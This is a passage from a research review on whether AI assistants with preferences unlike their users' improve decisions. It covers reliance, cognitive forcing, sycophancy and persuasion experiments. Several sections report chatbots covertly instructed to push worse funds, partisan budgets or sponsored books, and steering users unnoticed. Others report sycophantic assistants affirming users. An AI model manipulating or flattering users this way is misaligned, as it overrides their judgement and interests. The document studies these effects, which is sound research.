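The trial will record how people's assessments and confidence change, but it scores the quality of assessments by how close they are to the group's average, which may not suit a devil's advocate. If the critical chatbot helped one person notice a serious flaw that everyone else had missed, that person's assessment would move away from the average and count as worse.

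## Does the difference itself help, or the extra thought and changed reliance?

Suppose a clinic switches to software that gives more weight to missed cancers than its clinicians do, and the clinicians' decisions improve. The software may have shown them something they hadn't considered, such as how fast this kind of tumour grows. They may have looked at the cells for longer because it disagreed with them. Or they may just have followed it more often, which would help if it was more accurate than they were.

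The five views first disagree about which of these explanations is right. The clinic has a reason to want software whose preferences differ from its clinicians' only if the difference brings up new considerations, because a screen that asks clinicians to pause could also make them look for longer, and a message about the software's accuracy could also change how often they follow it. Someone who wants the stronger party to decide alone will suspect that people gain mostly by following a better AI more often. Someone who favours matching the assistant's preferences to the user's can agree that disagreement makes people think, but use the pause screen to get that effect. If an assistant is supposed to help by erring differently from its user or arguing against them, the difference has to achieve something that these simpler methods can't.

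An assistant doesn't always need different preferences to raise a new consideration, because one that shares the user's preferences but has better information might raise it too. Different preferences help only if they lead the assistant to notice or mention something it would otherwise leave out.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and each needs its own control group.

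| Explanation | What it predicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| New considerations | People follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice, mainly in cases where the consideration matters | A matched assistant that makes people think for just as long |
| Extra thought | Any prompt that makes people think for as long helps as much | A matched assistant with a pause or a neutral question |
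| Changed reliance | People follow right and wrong advice more often, or less often, by similar amounts | A matched assistant that people follow just as often |

Changed reliance can easily look like better judgement. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, and its users follow 70% of its right advice and override 40% of its wrong advice. They make 52.5 + 10 = 62.5 correct decisions. If they start following its advice ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they follow 80% of the right advice and override 30% of the wrong advice, and make 60 + 7.5 = 67.5 correct decisions. Their accuracy rises by five percentage points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

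If people follow an AI's advice more often by d, whether or not it is right, their accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1), where p is the share of the time the AI is right. The gain disappears when the AI is right half the time and becomes a loss below that. Researchers can therefore test for changed reliance by including enough cases where the AI is wrong.

Extra thought and new considerations are harder to separate, because both could help people recognise bad advice. A study that compares a divergent assistant only with an ordinary one can't show whether the extra thought or the new considerations helped.

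### Following more advice without judging it better

An experiment on used-car prices shows how to separate better judgement from greater agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 car listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, using the photographs, the written specifications, and both together. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both. Others also saw the two separate verdicts, so they could tell whether these agreed. Half of each group also got written explanations.

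The researchers plotted each group on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of the AI's correct advice that people followed, and the vertical axis shows the share of its wrong advice that they overrode. A group that got better at telling correct advice from wrong would move up and to the right. A group that agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was correct would move down and to the right, on a slope of −1. Because the AI was correct three times as often as it was wrong, a group could move along a slope of −3 without changing its overall accuracy.

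| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

From the simplest display to the fullest, the slope was −0.88, close to what we would expect if people simply agreed with the AI more often. With the simplest display, participants followed right advice 12 points more often than wrong advice (68% against 56%). With the fullest, the gap was 13 points (77% against 65%). So nearly all of the five-point gain in accuracy came from following the AI more often when it was usually right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right in only 40% of cases, the fullest display would lower their accuracy from 53% to 52%.

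The separate verdicts mattered only when they agreed. Showing them then raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 38% to 25%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether its advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

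When the separate verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict made almost no difference to what they did. This suggests that seeing a disagreement may not be enough to make people think harder. But ignoring the conflict was reasonable here, since it wasn't a sign of error and participants never found out which answers were right. The conflict was also between two parts of the AI's advice, and people might respond differently to an assistant that disagreed with them.

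The quick-to-flag AI in the experiment by Inkpen and colleagues looks more promising by the same measure, because its users rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. But some of them watched the video again after a flag, so extra thought could explain this result too.

### A deliberately bad forecasting assistant

If an assistant helps mainly by making people think, even one that gives poor advice might be useful. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues came close to testing this in *AI-augmented predictions* (2025). In November 2023, they asked people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The final sample was 991 people.

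One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to forecast carefully by starting from base rates (how often similar things had happened before), weighing arguments on both sides and stating its uncertainty. Another group could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts. The table shows each group's average error, scaled to make the questions comparable.

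| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, errors were 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. But when the researchers asked each assistant directly for its forecasts, the careful one was closer to the truth on every question. For refugee arrivals, for example, the careful assistant's forecast was 20% too high and the overconfident one's was 471% too high.

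Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself may have helped by making people deliberate. Results from the question about flights give this some support. When asked directly, the overconfident assistant gave an answer that was 46% too high and the careful one gave an answer that was 4% too low, but people using the overconfident one made smaller errors. They can't simply have copied those answers, although the assistant may have given them better ones in conversation.

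Most of the apparent tie between the assistants comes from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The answer was an enormous number, and some people seem to have thought the question was about the price of a bitcoin. The overconfident assistant's users gave much higher forecasts, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers hadn't planned to leave the question out, but the confusion is a good reason to do so.

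So the quality of the advice probably mattered, but even poor advice helped more than a weaker model that gave no forecasts. It isn't clear that deliberation was the reason. Someone who has no idea how many flights operate each day can learn something from an estimate that is 46% too high. The control group lacked both the stronger model and any forecasts to discuss, so the trial can't separate the effect of information from the effect of thinking. Adding a group that discussed the questions with GPT-4 Turbo for just as long, but got no numbers, would have helped to separate them.

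The trial also provides little evidence about preferences, because neglecting base rates is an error rather than a preference, and nobody matched either assistant to its user or set it to differ in a particular way. At most, the trial suggests that an assistant can be useful despite quite serious faults, which isn't a reason to add faults on purpose.

### Several AI advisers

A designer could also get disagreement by showing people several AIs instead of one that differs from them. More advisers could bring more considerations, but they could also pressure people to follow the majority. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw advice and explanations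 from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, but they were wrong in different cases.

Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

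The gain from three advisers doesn't show that disagreement made people think better, because they may just have had better advice to follow. If the AIs' mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The real figures were probably lower because the AIs had learned from the same data, but a majority was still likely to be better than a single adviser.

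Participants' behavior when their first answers differed from the majority's supports this. The table shows how often participants with three advisers switched to the majority's answer.

| Task | Advisers | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
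| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split two to one | 37% | 35% |

A dissenting adviser made people much less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. In every row, people followed right and wrong majorities at fairly similar rates, so they weren't very good at telling which to trust. Unlike in the used-car study, it was sensible to follow unanimous advisers more often, because they were right more often.

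With five advisers, one dissenter also reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but this didn't clearly improve people's choices. On the reoffending task, participants who first disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right 67% of the time, compared with 37% when one of the five dissented. When the panel split three to two, final answers were no more accurate than first answers, and people became less confident.

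Some participants said they felt they had to go along with a majority. To see whether social pressure mattered, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advisers. So participants may have treated agreement among advisers mostly as evidence that the answer was right, although the result doesn't rule out social pressure on some of them.

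An assistant that disagrees can keep people from following a majority that is wrong, but it can also talk them out of following one that is right. Anyone adding a dissenting AI should first find out how often the others are wrong.

### Making people think without disagreeing with them

Cognitive forcing tests the effect of extra thought more directly. It makes users think before they can accept an AI's output, for example by committing to their own answer or explaining a choice. The assistant doesn't need to disagree with them or have different preferences.

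Earlier experiments suggest that prompting people to think more can help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing makes people less likely to accept AI recommendations automatically, and for single decisions it does so more reliably than explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that questions that prompt people to reason about an AI's answer can help them spot false claims. If a simple question can do this, anyone who wants an assistant whose preferences differ from the user's has to show that it works better than the question.

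But extra thought doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that forcing sometimes makes people more likely to accept AI advice automatically.

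What people think about may matter more than how long they think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. In each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants judged whether the work was ready to use. The researchers put an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Before the final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan. Another had to say which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

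People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who imagined a step failing, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The study therefore doesn't show that either exercise reduced overreliance. Doing both was no better than looking for assumptions alone. But participants thought imagining a failure was more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which prompts work.

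In the assumptions exercise, GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for people to choose from, while the questions about failure came from a fixed template. People looking for assumptions therefore got some new ideas from the AI as well as a reason to think. Those ideas could explain why they did better, which would suggest that new considerations help more than extra thought.

The study's statistics are also hard to interpret. In the raw results, people who looked for assumptions judged the work most accurately. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the same group appeared least accurate, and their odds of judging correctly were less than half those of people who did no exercise. The order of which tasks were easier also reversed. Both reversals would make sense if the outcome was coded backwards in the adjusted model, but that is only a guess. Until someone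 resolves this, the study is weak evidence for any particular exercise.

Some experiments on AI advice, including Tsuchiya and Baba's, already use this kind of forcing, because participants answer before they see the advice. A divergent assistant may therefore add less in such an experiment than at work, though a workplace could get part of the benefit by asking people to answer first.

### Arguments for both answers

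An assistant can also give its user reasons to doubt an answer without taking the other side. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with an AI and then answered again. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer. The AI's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

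After the discussion, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The arguments didn't improve accuracy significantly more than discussion without them, and neither group beat the AI's 75%. But the arguments did make people move less towards the AI's answer. On average, their odds on that answer rose about threefold with the arguments and fivefold without them.

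Recchia and colleagues also found that the arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Either better judgement or less reliance on the AI could explain this. If people had become better at judging the AI, the arguments should have widened the gap between how far they moved towards its right answers and how far they moved towards its wrong ones, but there was no significant sign of this. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison that showed the benefit.

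Reading the arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate overall, even though slightly more of their answers were right. This may be because reading a plausible argument on each side leaves people less sure of an answer that deserves confidence.

Some participants discovered the AI's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, the AI's original answer was wrong but the participant ended up right. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. So people who ask the right questions can sometimes get useful considerations from an assistant even if its preferences don't differ from theirs.

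Doing more research doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check an AI's answers online, and people became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. Checking may not help much if people mainly look for support for what the AI has already told them.

### Differences in politics and personality

The most direct evidence that difference helps comes from *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, which reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. Participants did better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, and the benefit was larger when they encountered opposing views.

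We would expect that result if an opposed assistant raised points its user had missed. But people were also more engaged with the partisan assistants, so they may have done better because the disagreement made them pay more attention. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a neutral assistant that was just as engaging as the partisan ones, perhaps because it asked people questions.

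Personality offers a broader test of whether an assistant should resemble its user. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, had 1,258 people each work with GPT-4o for 40 minutes on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly instructed the model to be high or low in each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measured the same traits in the participants with a short questionnaire. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and another 1,168 people rated samples of them.

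Because the researchers assigned the AI's traits at random, people couldn't choose a partner they expected to like. These are some of the pairings that affected quality, with effects on the overall rating in standard deviations (SD) where the paper gives them:

| Person high in | AI high in | Effect on the advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Overall quality 0.39 SD lower |
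| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Overall quality 0.29 SD lower |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Overall quality 0.26 SD lower |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Better text and images |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |

The three largest effects were harmful, and all came from pairing people with an AI that was high in a different trait. Two of the matched pairings did well. But open people wrote better text with a conscientious AI, so difference wasn't always harmful. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are too coarse to explain which pairings work.

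Another language model then labelled the conversations. In the three worst pairings, the AI questioned or challenged its partner slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than an AI low in the same trait. This suggests that an assistant's personality can differ from its user's without leading to useful disagreement. An agreeable AI, for instance, may just do what a stubborn user says. If pushback is what helps, designers might do better to aim for it directly than to vary an assistant's personality.

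That explanation is tentative. The researchers didn't randomly assign how much the AI pushed back, so something else about these pairings could have lowered quality. The effects may also sound larger than they would be in practice, because they compare people at opposite ends of the scale for each human trait. Ju and Aral estimate the largest effect would change how often people click on an advertisement by about 2.7%. They also say nobody could have fully predicted which pairings would work, so a designer would probably have to test them again for a different task or model. Extraversion is also quite different from accepting more risk or caring more about missed cancers, so these results may not carry over to an assistant's preferences.

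### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether different preferences help, researchers would need to vary them while keeping participants' thought and reliance on the assistant the same. They could use a task like the breast-cell example. Each participant would first say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, then classify some samples alone, so the researchers knew their preferences and usual mistakes. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to assistants built on the same model.

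| Assistant | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Matched | The baseline |
| Matched, with a pause and a neutral question | Extra thought |
| Matched, with a message that changes how often people follow it | Changed reliance |
| Matched, but mentions what the divergent assistant would mention | New considerations without different preferences |
| Divergent, set to differ from this user | The difference itself |
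| Divergent, set to differ from another user chosen at random | Whether the difference has to suit the user |

A pilot study would show how long people spend with the divergent assistant and how often they follow it. The researchers could then adjust the pause and the message to produce the same time and overall reliance. They would choose the samples so that every assistant was right equally often, and include enough wrong advice to measure how well people reject it. They would also need to score the AI alone, in case always following it would score higher than every group.

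If the divergent assistant designed for each user did best, and its users followed its advice more often when it was right and overrode it more often when it was wrong, the difference itself would be helping. If the group with the pause did just as well, designers could get the same benefit by adding a pause to a matched assistant. If the matched assistant that mentioned the extra considerations did as well, the benefit would come from the information, and the assistant could keep its user's preferences. And if an assistant designed for someone else worked equally well, there would be little point in tailoring the difference to each user.

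The main score should use each participant's own view of how bad a miss is, not the researchers'. Participants should also write down their reasons in some cases, so the researchers can check whether those reasons include a point the assistant raised.

No experiment so far comes close to this design, partly because it needs many people. If individual accuracy varied as much as it did in the used-car experiment, detecting a difference of three percentage points between two groups would take about 230 people in each, or nearly 1,400 across all six. That is almost four times as many per group as Mishra and colleagues had, and allowing for several comparisons would raise the number further.

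## Are users steered by an assistant that differs, and will they accept one?

Suppose the clinic's new software flags a sample that a clinician would have left alone. Ideally, the clinician takes another look, remembering that the software treats a missed cancer as worse than they do. But if they start flagging whatever it flags, its preferences have replaced theirs. If they get tired of its warnings and turn it off, it can't help them.

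The five views also disagree about how likely these outcomes are and how much they matter. People who favour matching worry that users will adopt an assistant's leanings without noticing, which does little harm if the user already had them. An assistant that makes mistakes in different cases from its user, or argues against them, works as intended only if the user can judge when to side with it. Defenders of a cautious assistant may welcome some steering when it protects other people, but they need users to keep the assistant on. People who think the stronger party should decide alone object to steering only when the AI is the weaker party.

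### Pushing investors towards either fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could sway people's choices when one option was better whatever their preferences. Participants received 100 units of income in each of six periods and chose a fixed whole number of units, x, to invest in an index fund every period. They then picked one of two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

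The final payout is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. A pays more if x is 66 or less, and B if x is 67 or more, however the index performs. Cautious and bold investors who invest the same amount should therefore choose the same provider, so a wrong answer can't reflect a different attitude to risk.

Some participants chose alone. Others first talked to an adviser whom the researchers had randomly assigned to promote A or B. One group's adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Another group had the same chatbot but believed it came from their bank, and knew that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. The human advisers were either ordinary participants or people who said they worked as financial advisers, and they earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider they promoted.

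| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better provider. The chatbots raised that share by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on which provider they promoted. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. The chatbots were more persuasive than the ordinary participants, and the financial advisers, a smaller group, were almost as persuasive as the chatbots.

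Investors followed the ordinary chatbot 87% of the time when it was right and 66% of the time when it was wrong. People with no advice already favoured the better provider by 64% to 36%, a slightly wider gap, so the difference isn't evidence that investors were judging the chatbot's advice. The chatbot changed many choices without making people any better at telling the providers apart. On these figures, it is better than no advice only if it promotes the better provider more than about 55% of the time.

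People were also steered away from choices they usually got right alone. Among those who had invested enough to make B the better choice, 88% picked it without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted A. Some of the 88% may have picked B only because it had the lower management fee, which investors often look for.

In the experiment, someone who invested all their income would lose only about 6 pence on average by picking the wrong provider, so it was reasonable to trust a confident adviser instead of doing the arithmetic. People might be more careful with a pension, where small differences in fees add up over decades, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

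### Moving people across party lines

The fund choice had a right answer, but a divergent assistant would often disagree with its user about priorities, which may have no right answer. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this kind of disagreement in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a study of 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a mayor dividing money between four services, discussed a first budget with a chatbot, and then submitted a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

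People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when it opposed their own. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the total budget:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the Republicans' cut to veterans' services was small enough to be chance.

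In a second task, participants discussed policies that few people know much about, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. The results were less consistent. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a conservative one lowered both parties' support for liberal policies, but a liberal one didn't raise it. This may be because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in a liberal direction.

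The chatbots may not have replaced anyone's preferences. They used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different issues, such as public safety or inequality, so a Democrat who gave more to veterans might have been responding to a good point they had missed. But people were randomly assigned a chatbot, and Democrats who got the liberal one moved their budgets the other way. Someone who allowed for a chatbot's leaning would remember that it might omit the other side's best arguments.

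Participants weren't warned to do this, and only 54% of those with a partisan chatbot said afterwards that it was biased. Those who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected on some measures, but this was clear only among Democrats discussing conservative policies. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to know about AI or to notice bias, and the groups were small, so this is weak evidence that knowledge of AI protects people.

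In the stock-ranking experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, rather than dismissing it. Part of this is mechanical, because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move. People who rated their own expertise as low were also easier to influence.

### When advice changed nothing

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of charitable giving, had a very different result. About 420 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person, or no one. The rest of the 572 participants were the human advisers.

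People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was significant, but the study wasn't precise enough to rule out the AI lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1. People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so dislike of it doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect.

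The most likely explanation is that nobody had told the AI to promote anything. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to a donor, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. It affirmed the donor's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%.

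The study doesn't show that people can resist an assistant with different preferences, because the difference had mostly disappeared by the time the AI gave its advice. This is also a practical problem for anyone building a divergent assistant, since a model that makes different choices from its users in a test may still go along with them in conversation unless instructed to hold its position.

Other differences between the studies could matter. Most people know roughly how much of a £97 prize they would like to keep, but not which fund is cheaper or what to think about covenant marriage. The amount donors named before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave. Donors also stood to win real money, while the mayors were dividing an imaginary budget. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the donation study with chatbots instructed to argue for larger or smaller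 gifts. If donations still didn't change, the familiarity of the choice or the stakes would be a better explanation.

### Do people accept an assistant that disagrees?

An assistant's objections can't help people who stop asking it for advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared AI that affirmed users with AI that didn't, in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

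After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments, people rated the affirming AI's responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would therefore choose the affirming assistant.

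A 9% difference in ratings does not amount to rejection, however. The first experiment also can't show whether people liked the agreement or disliked being told they were wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Participants then chose which they would most like to keep talking to.

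The affirming version was the most popular, with 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy. That may be right, but 45% of people chose one of the other two versions after trying all three.

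In a longer study by the same researchers, 1,364 people either had no AI or talked to one of these versions 12 times over three weeks. People with the affirming version felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Dropout didn't differ significantly between the versions, and 84% of people with an AI finished every session. This suggests people tolerated the challenging version, but the researchers were paying them to stay, and an ordinary user can switch to a different app.

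People probably want comfort most when they discuss personal problems, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studied two other tasks. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. In the other, 198 different people got feedback on emails they had written. Everyone used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. Two sycophantic versions had mild or strong instructions to agree, and an ordinary version had neither kind of instruction.

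The first column of results below comes from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Policy discussions that left people less confident | Average gain in email score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 14% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 7% | 0.32 |
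| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 10% | 0.24 |

People rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. People also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap.

However, participants had little chance to see that the objective version was more accurate, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. People might accept more disagreement from an assistant they knew was usually right. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate disagreement from tone, so the objective version may just have seemed cold. If so, a friendlier assistant could disagree as often and lose less approval. Tone might also partly explain the low ratings that group members gave after working with an argumentative devil's advocate.

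The objective version didn't clearly help its users either. Their final emails were not significantly better than other users', and people changed their opinions about as often with every version. Neither task was a good test of whether disagreement improves decisions, but the study suggests that an assistant can lose approval without helping its users.

### Partners that get in the way

People may mind being overridden more than they mind an assistant that differs from them. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a video game in which a person and an AI caught moving targets for a shared score. One AI, called Ignorant, chased the most valuable targets as if it were playing alone. The other four took the person into account, for instance by avoiding a target the person was already chasing or by staying in a different area. Participants played with two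 of the five AIs and said which they preferred.

The AI called Ignorant scored the most points itself, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. The most popular AIs were chosen in 67% and 68% of theirs. The gap between the person's score and the AI's helped predict which partner people chose, but the scores themselves didn't. When targets were scarce, people also avoided AIs that took the targets they were chasing.

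An AI could be considerate without lowering the team's score much. People chose one such AI, called Omit, in 65% of its pairings when there were few targets and 62% when there were many. Its teams scored almost as much as those of another AI, Ignorant, with few targets and slightly more with many, though the second difference could easily be chance. Omit itself scored less than Ignorant, but its human partner made up for most or all of the loss.

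All five AIs shared the player's goal of a high score, so this isn't direct evidence about assistants with different preferences. But it suggests that users will accept some divergent assistants more readily than others. Pilots would probably dislike a co-pilot that kept cancelling their commands, even if it prevented crashes. They might accept one that was just as cautious about crashes but stepped in only when a crash was likely.

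### Who chooses the difference?

Users could choose how their assistant should differ from them. An investor who tends to panic in a crash might ask for a calmer assistant, and would then know how it differed from them and why. Even someone who thinks an assistant's preferences should match its user's could accept this, because the assistant would be serving the investor's wish to panic less.

The drawback is that people who most need a challenge may not ask for one, as the popularity of affirming AI suggests. Some people also object to being influenced at all. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to persuade users of it. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. The worry about bias is as much about who chooses the AI's position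 as about the AI having one.

There is good reason to worry about companies steering users. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose eBooks, some of them randomly labelled as sponsored in the AI's instructions or the search results. A chatbot that promoted the sponsored books made people much more likely to choose them than ordinary search placement did, and only 22% of its users noticed any bias. But according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the persuaded users were not significantly less willing to keep their book rather than take $1. Perhaps the sponsored books suited them about as well as the others, or perhaps the chatbot had changed what they wanted. If it had, their later satisfaction wouldn't show that the steering was harmless.

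An employer or regulator could choose how an assistant's preferences differ from its user's when other people bear the risk. For financial advice, Greubel and colleagues suggest a rule against recommending a product that never pays more than an equivalent one and sometimes pays less, unless the firm records why a particular client is an exception. That rule would have stopped the chatbot from promoting the worse provider. Rules like this can catch advice that is bad for everyone, but they don't settle how cautious a financial assistant should be or whose attitude to risk it should have, because a safe portfolio does better than a risky one in some years and worse in others.

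### What would users need to know?

The evidence so far suggests that telling people about an assistant's leaning doesn't stop it from steering them. Knowing about the bank's interest didn't make investors more resistant, and Greubel and colleagues note that disclosing sponsorship didn't significantly weaken the influence of the chatbot that sold eBooks. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes two similar results. In one study, labelling policy messages as AI-written didn't reduce their influence, even on people who believed the label. In another, warning users that a writing assistant was biased didn't eliminate its effect on their attitudes.

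Warnings can change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a label saying only that the adviser was an AI changed neither. Labels that explained how sycophantic AI behaves and what it can do to people changed how users saw the AI, but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. The paper suggests a warning might even give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

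People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries. But the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it the more influential source. The donors, by contrast, thought highly of the AI's advice but acted much the same as everyone else. So a company can't use people's stated trust in its assistant to determine whether it is steering them.

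Most of the disclosures in these studies left out information that users would need to correct for the bias, so the studies don't show that all disclosure is useless. The investors knew that the bank had a stake in their choice, but not which provider it wanted them to pick. Suspicion also doesn't help much if someone has no better way to decide. An investor who ignored the chatbot would still have had to work out the fees, and more than a third of people got that wrong on their own.

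Feedback might help more than a warning. When people found out after each answer whether an overconfident AI was right, they soon learned to correct for its overconfidence. But users of an assistant whose preferences differ from theirs may never find out whether its advice was good, particularly when the disagreement is about values.

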